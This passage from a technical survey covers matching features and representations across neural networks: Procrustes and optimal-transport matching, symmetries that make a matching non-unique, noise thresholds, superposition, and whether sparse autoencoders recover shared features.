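Wasserstein Procrustes extends to three or more sets in the same way that GPA extends ordinary Procrustes. Suppose there are m sets of feature directions, X₁, …, X_m, with the same number of rows and columns. Give each set its own permutation Pᵢ and orthogonal matrix Qᵢ, and minimise

||P₁X₁Q₁ − G||² + … + ||P_mX_mQ_m − G||²,

where G is the average of the matched and rotated sets. The loop is the same as in GPA, except that before rotating each set we match its rows to the rows of G by linear assignment. This extra step can't raise the total residual either. Each round needs only one assignment and one rotation per set, and the matches between sets are automatically consistent, as the rotations are in GPA.

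The starting point matters even more than with two sets. If the initial matchings are random, each row of G is an average of unrelated directions. With nine sets of nearly perpendicular directions of length 1, this average has a length of about one third and does not closely resemble any of the features. Fitting the sets to it would mostly fit noise. A better start is to add the sets one at a time, as Gower did, and match each new set to the current average using clusters or known pairs. An early mistake would affect every later match, so the procedure is worth repeating with a different set first.

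Having several sets also makes it possible to check the matchings without known pairs. After matching each pair of dictionaries separately, one can follow a latent from the first dictionary to the second, on to the third, and back to the first. If it comes back as a different latent, at least one of the three matchings is wrong. The check misses errors that cancel, as when the matchings into and out of the third dictionary swap the same two latents.

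## When geometry alone does not fix the matching

The methods in the previous section can return the wrong matching because the search is hard. An optimiser that always found the smallest residual could also return the wrong matching, because several matchings may share that residual.

### Relabellings that leave the fit unchanged

Let X be a dictionary whose rows are unit-length feature directions. Let Y = P₀XQ₀, where P₀ reorders the rows and Q₀ rotates the space. There is no noise, and every feature in X has a match in Y. The task is to recover P₀ from X and Y.

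The entries of K = XXᵀ are now cosines, because every direction has length 1. Suppose some relabelling R of the features leaves this table unchanged, so RKRᵀ = K. Then RX and X have identical inner products. As with two activation matrices, they can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so RX = XU for some orthogonal matrix U. *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) has a short proof. Since X = RᵀXU, we get

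Y = P₀XQ₀ = (P₀Rᵀ)X(UQ₀).

The matching P₀Rᵀ, with the rotation UQ₀, therefore fits Y perfectly, as the true matching does. Conversely, if P and some rotation fit Y perfectly, then P₀ᵀP is a relabelling that leaves K unchanged. So there are exactly as many perfect matchings as relabellings that preserve K, including the identity, and the matching is unique only if the identity is the only such relabelling.

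If all n features are perpendicular to one another, K is the identity matrix and every relabelling preserves it. All n! matchings then fit perfectly, more than 3.6 million of them for ten features. The same happens when the cosines are all equal but nonzero, as in a regular simplex, a set of directions with equal angles between every pair. *Numerically erasure-robust frames* (2012) describes the symmetries of a regular simplex, which include every reordering of its members. The three directions 120° apart in the earlier example of superposition form a regular simplex, so all six matchings fit them equally well.

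Unequal cosines can determine the matching. Suppose features A and B have cosine 0.1, A and C have 0.2, and B and C have 0.3. Every relabelling changes at least two of these cosines, so only the true matching fits perfectly. If the cosines in the second dictionary contain errors below 0.05, they keep their order and the true matching is still the best. Larger errors can reverse the order. If the second dictionary has 0.16 for A and B and 0.14 for A and C, swapping B with C fits better than the true matching, with a sum of squared differences of 0.0032 instead of 0.0072.

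This example also depends on allowing only rotations and reflections. If stretching were allowed, all six matchings would fit again, because an invertible linear map can carry three linearly independent directions onto one another in any order. In *The symmetry group of a finite frame*, Vale and Waldron define the symmetries of a set of vectors using invertible linear maps, and calculate these symmetries from the inner products of a standardised version of the set.

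### Nearly orthogonal dictionaries

The squared cosines between a direction and the 768 axes of GPT2-small's residual stream sum to 1, so they average 1/768. The cosine between two unrelated directions therefore typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.036. Three unrelated features might have pairwise cosines of −0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, and errors just above 0.01 in opposite directions could swap the order of the last two.

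A large dictionary provides more evidence, because each latent has a cosine with every other latent and the right matching must be consistent with all of them. The usefulness of this evidence depends on the size of the errors relative to the differences between cosines. If the errors stay the same size while the features become closer to perpendicular, it becomes harder to identify features from the geometry.

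Researchers often want perpendicular features, which conflicts with the aim of matching features by their geometry. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores an SAE by the average absolute cosine between its decoder directions, with 0 as the ideal. A dictionary with a perfect score would be impossible to match by its geometry.

Large dictionaries can't be fully orthogonal. For 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions, the matrix K of pairwise cosines has at most 768 nonzero eigenvalues, which sum to 24,576, so its squared entries must sum to at least 24,576²/768. The root-mean-square cosine between distinct latents therefore can't fall below 0.0355, only slightly less than the value for random directions. Near-orthogonality is a greater danger for small sets of features, such as a few hundred that a researcher has picked out for study.

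Real dictionaries also contain pairs of directions that are much closer than chance would produce. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) find that the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions in a pretrained SAE often exceeds √(20 ln h/d), a bound that some set of h directions in d dimensions can always meet. For the dictionary above, the bound is 0.51, whereas the closest pair among as many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.2. Close pairs give a matching algorithm usable information, although the two members of a pair are easy to confuse.

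A symmetry may also affect only part of a dictionary. For example, a model might place seven features for the days of the week evenly around a circle, with all seven having the same cosine with any given feature outside it. Rotating and reflecting the circle would then give 14 matchings that fit perfectly, only one of which pairs all seven days correctly. In a real model, Saturday is probably closer to features for leisure than Tuesday is, and the matching would depend entirely on such differences.

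Known pairs help only if the geometry connects them to the remaining features. With n perpendicular features, k known pairs still leave (n − k)! matchings that fit perfectly. But if a dictionary has more than 768 features in 768 dimensions, 768 known pairs with linearly independent directions would fix the rotation, which without noise would determine every remaining match.

### Symmetry in whole representation spaces

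*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano et al., 2026) presents a theory, based on two premises, of when the alignment of two whole representation spaces is unique.

Syrota and colleagues first assume that the data lie near a smooth, bounded and connected surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the raw data. The data must cover this surface with a smooth density that is nowhere zero. Noise may push an observation off the surface, but the nearest point on the surface must still be the one it came from.

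The second premise is that each model gives every point on the surface its own representation, and that the correspondence is smooth in both directions. A model is then a coordinate system for the surface, much as two maps of the Earth can use different projections. If f_a and f_b turn the representations of models a and b back into data points, the correct alignment is

A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a,

which goes from a representation in model a to its data point and on to that point's representation in model b.

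Without pairs, we can only compare distances and densities. Straight-line distances are generally unsuitable, because one model may stretch a region that the other compresses. Syrota and colleagues instead use the pullback distance, which is the length of the shortest path along the data surface between the data points corresponding to two representations. They estimate it from how the decoder's output changes as the representation changes. Under the two premises, both models give the same pullback distance for every pair of data points.

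They then prove that A is the only map that preserves these distances and the density if and only if the data have no symmetry. A symmetry S moves points around the surface without changing any distance or the density. If such an S exists, f_b⁻¹ ∘ S ∘ f_a fits everything we can observe as well as A does. S plays the same role as the relabelling R did for a finite dictionary.

If the data cover a sphere evenly, every rotation and reflection of the sphere is a symmetry of the data. Concentrating the data around one point leaves only the rotations about the axis through that point and the reflections across planes containing that axis. Adding a second, smaller concentration elsewhere leaves only the reflection across the plane that contains both the axis and the second point. Adding a third concentration off that plane removes this reflection too.

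Syrota and colleagues generalise this argument to show that densities generically have no symmetry. An arbitrarily small change to a density can remove every symmetry, and a sufficiently small change to a density without symmetry can't create one. Exact symmetry is therefore a special case, but real data may still be nearly symmetric. If only a tiny bump breaks a density's symmetry, the alignment is unique in theory, but a researcher with a few thousand samples may not detect the bump.

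Training can also push representations towards symmetry. Contrastive training pulls the representations of related inputs together and pushes others apart, which tends to spread them evenly over a sphere. Some other methods push them towards a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. Syrota and colleagues point out that every rotation preserves both distributions, so straight-line distances between such representations could not identify A. Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec aligned text encoders of this kind very accurately, so in practice the spread is evidently uneven enough to be useful.

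### Experiments on spheres, faces and lung cells

Syrota and colleagues built a method on this theory, Neural Gromov–Monge Alignment (NGMA). It first describes each point by the distribution of its distances to all the others, and pairs points with similar distributions. This pairing step is a linear program, so every local optimum is global. NGMA then shifts in stages to Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which compares individual distances, and finally fits a smooth map, which doesn't have to be a rotation, to the resulting pairs.

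In tests on spheres, the two models differed by a known rotation and their samples shared no points. The linear program recovered the rotation to within 5° for two asymmetric distributions. For the even distribution and the one with a single concentration, the error stayed large regardless of the number of points, as the theorem predicts.

They next aligned variational autoencoders, models that compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct it. Training pushes these vectors towards a chosen distribution, the prior. Each alignment used 3,000 images per model (7,500 for the faces in CelebA), and no image was used for both models. The table gives the share of test images whose own representation in the other model ranked first among 10,000 candidates (19,962 for CelebA). For the competing methods, GeoWarP and mini-vec2vec, it gives the better of the two results.

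| Images | Priors | NGMA | Best competing unpaired method | Rigid map fitted to true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | both Gaussian | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| Digits (MNIST) | different | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.512 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | both Gaussian | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.782 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | different | 0.871 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Faces (CelebA) | both Gaussian | 0.804 | 0.567 | 0.993 |
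| Faces (CelebA) | different | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.990 |

When models of clothes had different priors, even a rigid map fitted to the true pairs almost always failed, so the competing methods had no good rotation to find. NGMA's choice of distance explains much of its advantage there. Between models with different priors, pullback distances had correlations above 0.97 for both digits and clothes, while straight-line distances had correlations of 0.71 for digits and 0.61 for clothes.

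The faces are the clearest case of a near-symmetry. Flipping a photograph of a face from left to right gives another plausible photograph, so the flip almost preserves the distribution. NGMA succeeded in 28 of 35 runs. In the other seven it matched faces to their mirror images, with an accuracy of 0.87–0.99 counting the mirror image as correct and at most 0.11 otherwise. The averages in the table therefore combine successful runs with mirrored ones. Gromov-Wasserstein matching alone failed in ten runs, so starting from the linear program prevented three of those failures.

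A harder test used two models trained on different lung cells. NGMA matched up to 38% of 10,000 new cells to the right partner and about 90% to a cell of the right type. As with GeoWarP on photographs and captions, coarse structure was much easier to recover than individual matches.

These results support the theory, but all the models were fairly small autoencoders with equal numbers of latent dimensions. The guarantees also apply only to the global optimum, which NGMA may not reach. The premises fit language models less naturally, because text is discrete and it is unclear what the smooth surface would be.

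### From a surface to a list of features

A dictionary violates several of these premises. Its latents are separate directions and don't form a connected surface, so there is no shortest path between them. One can use the cosines between decoder directions instead, but no theorem guarantees that two models give the same cosines. Two dictionaries also don't always contain the same features, whereas Syrota and colleagues assume that both models represent the whole surface.

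A dictionary also has no density, because each latent appears only once. There are no concentrations to break a symmetry, so the proof that symmetry is exceptional doesn't apply. A researcher could instead use how often each latent is active. This would distinguish three perpendicular features that are active on 1%, 2% and 5% of words, even though their cosines are all zero. It works less well for thousands of latents, because many have similar frequencies. The frequencies also depend on the text and on how the SAE was trained.

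The closest result to the finite problem is from Syrota and colleagues, who consider two models that represent the same observations in an unknown order. They prove that three or more random observations determine the order with probability 1, even if they are drawn uniformly from a sphere. Although the sphere is symmetric, the distances between random points on it are almost certainly all different. Feature directions that resembled random draws could also be matched by their distances. Perpendicular features can't be matched this way because every pair is the same distance apart (√2).

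### How much noise is too much

A unique answer is of little use if small errors change it or if no practical algorithm can find it. Statisticians study both problems with a simple model. They draw n random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, copy them, shuffle and rotate the copy, and add noise to it. Let ρ be the correlation between a vector and its noisy counterpart once the rotation is undone, so ρ = 1 means no noise.

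If there is too much noise, the pairs can't be recovered even when the rotation is known. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (Wee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for n vectors in d dimensions, with d much larger than ln n, one can recover almost all the pairs if the squared correlation ρ² is above 2 ln n/d, but no method can recover any fixed fraction of them if it is below. For 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions, the threshold is ρ² = 0.026, or a correlation of about 0.16. This is roughly the point at which the true partner is no closer than the closest of 24,576 unrelated vectors. The impossibility result also holds when the rotation is unknown, because there is then less information to work with.

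Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* that, when the rotation is unknown, the best-fitting matching and rotation recover almost all pairs in high dimensions as the noise goes to zero. If the noise has standard deviation σ per coordinate, their bound on the share of wrong pairs is the largest of 60σ² and two terms that depend on n and d. At σ = 0.05, this guarantees at most 85% correct pairs, even though ρ is almost 0.999. This is only a guarantee, so the true limit on the noise could be much higher.

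Even and colleagues also distinguish finding a point's true partner from finding a point near that partner. In a low-dimensional space, 10,000 points lie so close together that slight noise can swap neighbours, though the rotation remains easy to estimate. In high dimensions, random points are all far apart, so the two goals coincide. They may still differ for real dictionaries, which contain close pairs.

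*High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* lowers the limit considerably, proving that exact recovery is possible once ρ² exceeds a constant times the larger of (ln n)/d and √((ln n)/n). In the example, the larger term is 0.02, but the proof doesn't specify the constant. The method must solve a quadratic assignment problem exactly, so it is impractical for large n.

The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that needs ρ² above about 0.58, or a correlation above about 0.76. The algorithm computes a signature for each vector by summing products of coordinates over many tree-shaped patterns of vectors and axes. The patterns use each axis in pairs, so corresponding signatures stay correlated despite the unknown rotation. Between the two limits, the data determine the matching, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it or whether one exists.

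Using more than two networks may make the matching easier. Wee and colleagues show that with K noisy copies and known rotations, the required ρ² between any two copies falls from 2 ln n/d to K/(K − 1) times ln n/d. A third copy lowers it from 0.026 to 0.020 in the example. When ρ² is between these values, one can recover almost all of the pairs from three copies but essentially none from two, because a proposed triple has to agree in all three comparisons. It remains to be shown whether a third copy helps as much when the rotations are unknown.

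These thresholds describe random vectors in the limit of large n, with a partner for every vector, so they are only a rough guide to real dictionaries. A researcher can test a particular dictionary more directly by adding noise to a copy, shuffling and rotating the copy, and trying to match it to the original. If the algorithm returns a wrong matching with a larger residual than the true one, the search has failed. If the wrong matching has a smaller residual, the noise has made it a better fit than the true one. If a wrong matching fits perfectly without noise, the dictionary has a symmetry, and a better optimiser would not help.

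## Polysemantic neurons and features in superposition

The dictionaries in the previous section were rotated copies of each other, sometimes with added noise. But two networks can represent exactly the same features in arrangements that no rotation relates. The arrangement also determines what each neuron responds to, and few neurons respond to one simple thing. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, in which a short explanation captured more than half the variance of a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

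### A test for rotations and linear maps

Suppose networks a and b share the feature values Z but have different mixing matrices, so that Y_a = ZA_a and Y_b = ZA_b. Suppose also that Z has full column rank, meaning that no feature's values are a weighted sum of the other features' values. This requires at least as many inputs as features and rules out features that are always active together in fixed proportion, because the activations depend only on the combined direction of such features.

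As Lu and colleagues proved, a rotation or reflection carries Y_a exactly onto Y_b if and only if Y_aY_aᵀ = Y_bY_bᵀ. Since Y = ZA and K = AAᵀ, this condition is

ZK_aZᵀ = ZK_bZᵀ.

When Z has full column rank, it has a left inverse, L = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ. Multiplying both sides by L on the left and Lᵀ on the right gives K_a = K_b. Conversely, if K_a = K_b, the two sides are equal. So a rotation can exactly align the networks if and only if the feature directions have the same lengths and the same angles between them in both networks.

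A linear map M from a to b must satisfy ZA_aM = ZA_b, and multiplying by L gives A_aM = A_b. The columns of A_aM are weighted sums of the columns of A_a. An exact linear map therefore exists if and only if the column space of A_b (the set of all weighted sums of its columns) lies within that of A_a.

If two features are perpendicular in network a and 60° apart in network b, K differs between the networks, so no rotation can align them, but a linear map can. More generally, if the feature directions in network a are linearly independent, the columns of A_a span all F dimensions, and a linear map to network b exists whatever A_b is.

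Superposition removes this guarantee, because F directions cannot be linearly independent in a space of fewer than F dimensions. The N columns of A_a span a subspace of at most N dimensions in the F-dimensional feature space, and the columns of A_b generally span a different subspace. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the two mixing matrices are random and unrelated, the best linear map explains about N/F of the variance in network b. For 24,576 features in 768 neurons, that is about 3%.

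Real networks match much better than this. For instance, Sadeghi and Becker's linear maps transferred probes between language models with most of their accuracy intact. Either the mixing matrices of real networks are related, or a small number of features account for most of the variance. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, describe the evidence for superposition as ample. But we can't apply the test directly, because nobody knows Z or A for a real network.

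### Four features in two neurons

A small example shows how badly alignment can go wrong. Four features share two neurons, and the two models place the feature directions at the same four angles, except that features 2 and 3 have changed places:

| Angle | Model a | Model b |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | feature 1 | feature 1 |
| 90° | feature 2 | feature 3 |
| 180° | feature 3 | feature 2 |
| 270° | feature 4 | feature 4 |

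In both models the directions point to the corners of the same square, so without labels the two sets coincide perfectly. Four rotations and four reflections each give a perfect fit, but none gives the correct correspondence between features.

This is because rotations and reflections keep opposite directions opposite. Features 1 and 3 are opposite in model a but not in model b, so no fit can match both correctly. The same is true of features 2 and 4. Every perfect fit therefore mislabels at least two of the four features. Leaving the square unchanged mislabels exactly two, and some other fits mislabel all four.

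No linear map is correct either, because a linear map that sends d to e must send −d to −e. The true matching was among the perfect fits for the symmetric dictionaries of the previous section, but it isn't here. K_b is a reordered copy of K_a and not equal to it, and we can't detect the difference from unlabelled directions.

Comparing the models' activations on shared inputs does reveal it. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best rotation of model a's activations predicts model b's no better than a constant does, because the squared residual is as large as model b's total variance. The best linear map accounts for half of that variance.

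Yet both models may contain all the information about the features. Suppose feature values are never negative and only one feature is active at a time. As with the three directions 120° apart, projecting model a's activations onto its feature directions and setting negative values to zero recovers the feature values exactly. Multiplying these values by A_b then gives model b's activations. This translation succeeds where every linear map fails because setting negative values to zero is a nonlinear step.

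The models do differ when two features are active together. Equal amounts of features 1 and 3 cancel in model a, as if neither were active, but not in model b. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that it should count as genuine misalignment when one system can separate two features and the other cannot. A difference only in how the features are arranged should not count as misalignment if the question is which features the models share.

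### How mixing lowers similarity scores

Common similarity scores don't make that distinction. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Liu and colleagues prove that with many inputs linear CKA is approximately

tr(K_aK_b) / √(tr(K_a²) tr(K_b²)).

This is the cosine between the two K matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. The feature values no longer appear, so the score depends only on how the models arrange their features. In the four-feature example, the score is 0.5 even though the models have identical features.

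For independent random mixing matrices with Gaussian entries, the formula gives about N/(N + F). Two models that each represent the same 1,000 features with 100 neurons would score about 0.09. By the same calculation, two models with 300 neurons each that share only 700 of their 1,000 features would score about 0.16. The second pair scores higher despite sharing fewer features because its models have more neurons per feature. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. They suggest that having more neurons per feature may also explain why larger models tend to get higher similarity scores, though their calculation assumes independent mixing matrices, which real models may not have.

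Matching individual neurons has the same problem. Longon and colleagues again assume uncorrelated features with equal variance and scale each neuron's column of A to length 1. The correlation between a neuron in model a and one in model b is then the inner product of their columns.

Suppose every neuron in model a responds to a single feature, while every neuron in model b mixes n features equally. A column with unit norm and n equal nonzero entries has entries of 1/√n, so even the best pairs have a correlation of only 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four.

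The score can also fall when both models mix the same number of features per neuron. If model a pairs features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while model b pairs them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, each neuron shares one of its two features with its best partner, and their correlation is 0.5.

Gurnee and colleagues required a language-model neuron's match to exceed the rotated baseline by more than 0.5. A neuron that mixes four features equally could not meet this threshold when matched against single-feature neurons, even if the two models had identical features. The 1–5% of neurons that passed is therefore not an estimate of how many features the models share.

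Longon and colleagues write that the matching score is 1 if and only if the columns of A_a and A_b are the same up to order and sign. This would be true if the score used absolute correlations, but they define it with signed ones. If a neuron in model b is the exact negative of one in model a, their correlation is −1, and pairing them lowers the average. The discrepancy matters less for SAE latents, since their activations are usually zero or above and so can't be negatives of each other.

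### When sparse features can be recovered

One remedy is to recover the features in each model first and match those instead of the neurons. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions for recovering the features. The conditions are that at most k features are active on any input and that A has the restricted isometry property, meaning that A roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector of feature values.

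The standard theorem requires A to change the squared length of any vector with up to 2k nonzero entries by less than a fraction √2 − 1, or about 41%. The condition covers 2k entries rather than k because two inputs with k active features each can differ in up to 2k features. If A cannot shrink any such difference to zero, two different sets of feature values can't produce the same activations.

Longon and colleagues conclude that if both mixing matrices satisfy this condition, an exact recovery method will return the same features from both models, though possibly in a different order. The matching score then rises to 1, however differently the two models' neurons mix the features.

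The four-feature example fails the condition even with one active feature, because setting feature 1 to 1 produces the same activations in model a as setting feature 3 to −1. Recovery worked there only because we ruled out negative values. By contrast, a large random Gaussian matrix very probably satisfies the condition if N is at least some constant times k ln(F/k). For 24,576 features with 32 active at once, k ln(F/k) is about 213, so 768 neurons might be enough, but the constant isn't known in general.

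Compressed sensing also assumes that we know A. An SAE has to learn the feature directions from the activations alone, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will find the right ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known features from artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed F = 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with k = 20 features active on average, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. The test is demanding because k ln(F/k) is about 101, close to the number of dimensions. When all features were equally common, the TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three types recovered almost none, although they reconstructed about two thirds of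 the variance.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, though all explained about 71% of the variance. Most of the features they found were among the most common. Two SAEs could therefore reconstruct the data well and match well on common features while both miss most of the rare ones.

Liu and colleagues also used TopK SAEs, on 1,024 artificial features with 32 or 64 active. They measured agreement by how well a linear regression on one model's latents predicted the other model's. With SAEs trained on the true feature values, agreement stayed close to 1 when N was above k ln(F/k), even where the neurons agreed poorly. SAEs trained only on the activations came fairly close to this in the same range. Regression is a lenient measure because each prediction can combine many latents, so a high score shows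 that the latents contain the right information but not that they match one to one.

### Toy models and image classifiers

Longon and colleagues tested the effect on one-to-one matching with small networks trained to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active on 10% of inputs, and the training objective gave some features more weight than others. For each size they trained two networks from different seeds.

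The weights of these networks show directly which features each neuron mixes. For the features both networks represented well, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. So the networks arranged the same features differently, consistent with the theory's assumption.

Longon and colleagues then trained a separate TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network and computed the soft matching score between the two sets of latents. They did the same for pairs of ImageNet classifiers trained from different seeds, using a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table shows whether agreement was higher or lower between latents than between neurons, and its last column gives the result for a linear regression from one set to the other.

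| Networks compared | Soft matching | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, 8 neurons | lower | lower |
| Toy model, 16 neurons | higher | lower |
| Toy model, 32 neurons | higher | higher |
| ResNet50, intermediate layer | lower | lower |
| ResNet50, deep layer | higher | lower |
| ViT-B/16, intermediate layer | higher | lower |
| ViT-B/16, deep layer | higher | lower |

With 32 neurons, both toy models represented nearly all 64 features, and the soft matching score between their latents approached 1. Longon and colleagues suspect that the score fell with 8 neurons because the two networks had few features in common, but poor recovery is another possible reason. Recovering k active features out of F takes roughly k ln(F/k) neurons. With about 6.4 features active at once, that is about 15, which is more than 8 and slightly less than 16. This is only a rough guide, since a small network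 leaves out the less important features and so has fewer to recover.

For the intermediate layer of ResNet50, they suggest that the features may already have been fairly well separated, so the SAE had little mixing to undo and added errors. They had no independent measure of mixing in that layer, so this is a guess. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that two SAEs can also learn different features when trained identically on the same network. That alone would lower the score.

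SAEs help regression less than one-to-one matching because regression can already undo much of the mixing by combining neurons, while matching cannot undo any. The errors of two SAEs can then easily outweigh the benefit to regression, which explains the seemingly contradictory regression results.

Regression improves more reliably when latents replace only the first network's neurons. This is because, if an SAE recovers Z from network a, A_b maps those features linearly to the neurons of network b, even when no linear map exists from Y_a to Y_b. Longon and colleagues found that latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's own neurons did. Latents also predicted brain responses to photographs better than neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer in one person, with similar patterns in three others.

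### Sparse features and dense activations

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) made a broader comparison of 24 text and image models with up to 4 billion parameters. Six of the models represent both text and images, which gave 30 representations in all. They trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on each representation of a set of captioned photographs. In random samples of 1,000 items, they then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each representation and counted how many of these neighbours two representations shared.

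The overlap was usually higher for the sparse latents than for the original dense activations, especially between image and text models. There is a simple reason to expect this. If two inputs have feature values z₁ and z₂, the inner product of their activations is

z₁Kz₂ᵀ.

When the feature directions have length 1, the diagonal of K counts the features that both inputs share, and this count should be the same in every model. The off-diagonal entries add interference between different features, which depends on how each model arranges them. Computing similarity from the feature values alone replaces K with the identity and removes the interference.

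Most of the exceptions were pairs of models of the same kind of data. Bangachev and colleagues point out that such models may arrange their features similarly, so that they also share interference, which adds to their agreement. Many of these pairs also already agreed so well that there was little room for improvement.

However, when they counted the 100 nearest neighbours instead of ten, the overlap was consistently lower for the sparse latents. They attribute this to 100 being a large part of the 1,000-item sample, and they expect models to agree only on which items are very similar. This is plausible, but it means sparse features improve agreement about close neighbours and not about the space as a whole.

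Neighbour overlap doesn't require individual latents to correspond, so Bangachev and colleagues also matched the latents one to one by linear assignment. They compared the score with the best score after shuffling the items in one model, which destroys real correspondence but leaves the latents as sparse as before. The true score was higher by thousands of standard deviations, so the matches were not due to chance. But the scores barely vary between shuffles, so even a modest advantage can amount to thousands of standard deviations. The comparison also doesn't measure how many latents have a good partner.

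### Whether the autoencoders create the agreement

All these studies measure agreement after an SAE has transformed the activations, so some of the agreement may come from the SAE rather than the networks. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing features.

SAE latents are sparse and more numerous than the neurons, which could by itself raise a matching score. As a control, Longon and colleagues replaced one of the two trained SAEs with a randomly initialised SAE of the same design. If the trained pair scores higher than this mixed pair, size and sparsity alone can't explain the difference.

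This control doesn't address a second possibility, that SAE training itself produces the agreement. Two SAEs trained with the same objective on responses to the same photographs might both pick out obvious groups, such as pictures of snow, whether or not either network treats snow as a feature. Bangachev and colleagues' shuffled items don't rule this out either, because shuffling destroys this agreement along with any agreement between the networks' own features. A more direct test would be to train SAEs on untrained networks' responses to the same photographs. If their latents matched nearly as well as those from trained networks, most of the agreement would have to come from the photographs and the SAEs.

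The toy models are the best evidence against the objection, because their true features are known. At every size, the latents matched the true feature values better than the neurons did. In these networks, at least, the SAEs mostly recovered features that were already there.

The evidence is weaker for real networks. Liu and colleagues compared two image models, DINO and CLIP, across 630 pairs of layers. In most cases, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's neurons did. But they trained the two SAEs jointly, with an objective that rewarded each model's latents for reconstructing the activations of both models. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the training objective, even though they measured it on new images.

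Latents can make sense to a human reader even when their directions remain close to random ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model, Gemma-2-2B, while forcing every decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. One language model then wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE. Two matched latents with similar descriptions therefore need not represent a feature of either network.

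Agreement between SAEs may also be easier to find in groups of latents than in single ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used optimal transport, the method behind soft matching, to compare latents from different SAEs. The latents' activations showed no clear alignment on random data, but aligned strongly on inputs that varied along one continuous property, such as hue. Individual latents responded to limited ranges of hue, and those ranges differed between SAEs, but together the latents described the same circle of colours.

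## Maps that are not rotations

No rotation can exactly align two features that are 90° apart in model a and 60° apart in model b. If each feature has length 1, the best rotation lines up the midpoints of the two angles, which leaves each feature 15° from its counterpart. The squared distance between unit vectors 15° apart is 2 − 2 cos 15°, or about 0.068, so the total squared residual for the two features is about 0.136.

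A linear map can align two sets of features exactly even when the angles between them differ across models, which a rotation cannot do. If model a's features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and model b's are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the matrix with model b's features as its rows maps a's features exactly onto b's. Rotations also cannot correct differences in scale. If the features are perpendicular in both models but the second is twice as long in model b, the best rotation leaves a squared residual of 1, while a linear map removes it by doubling one axis. The scale factors in generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) remove only part of this residual because they resize the whole configuration at once.

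The error is sometimes harmless. In the 60° example, each rotated feature is still much closer to its own counterpart than to the other feature, so a rotation is good enough to pair them. With thousands of features packed closely together, an error of 15° could easily leave a rotated feature closer to the wrong feature than to its counterpart.

### Canonical correlation and regression

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of network a's neurons and a weighted sum of network b's neurons that have the highest possible correlation across the shared inputs. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The same result comes from whitening each centred activation matrix and then solving an ordinary Procrustes problem. Whitening replaces Y by

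Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2),

whose columns are uncorrelated and all have length 1. The singular values in the Procrustes step are then the canonical correlations. In the 60° example, if the two features are uncorrelated and equally variable, whitening opens the angle to 90°, and a rotation does the rest.

Whitening also gives every direction equal weight, no matter how little the activations vary along it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) criticizes measures of this kind for giving the same score to networks that match only in their largest principal components and to networks that match only in their smallest. A compromise is to whiten partially. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a family of methods with one adjustable parameter, where 0 gives CCA and 1 gives Procrustes.

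Regression is another way to use the extra freedom. An affine map multiplies the activations of network a by an unrestricted matrix and adds a constant vector, both chosen to predict network b's activations with the least squared error. A small neural network can replace the affine map if the relation is nonlinear. Unlike rotations, regressions fitted in opposite directions are generally not inverses of each other. If two standardised neurons have a correlation of 0.5, regression multiplies by 0.5 in each direction, so a round trip shrinks every value to a quarter of its size.

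### Good fits by accident

With no more inputs than neurons, a linear map can fit almost anything. Suppose the n rows of Y_a are linearly independent, which requires at least n neurons. Then the matrix

M = Y_aᵀ(Y_aY_aᵀ)⁻¹Y_b

gives Y_aM = Y_b exactly, even if Y_b is a table of random numbers. This is the reason for the earlier objection that allowing any invertible linear map makes matching too easy.

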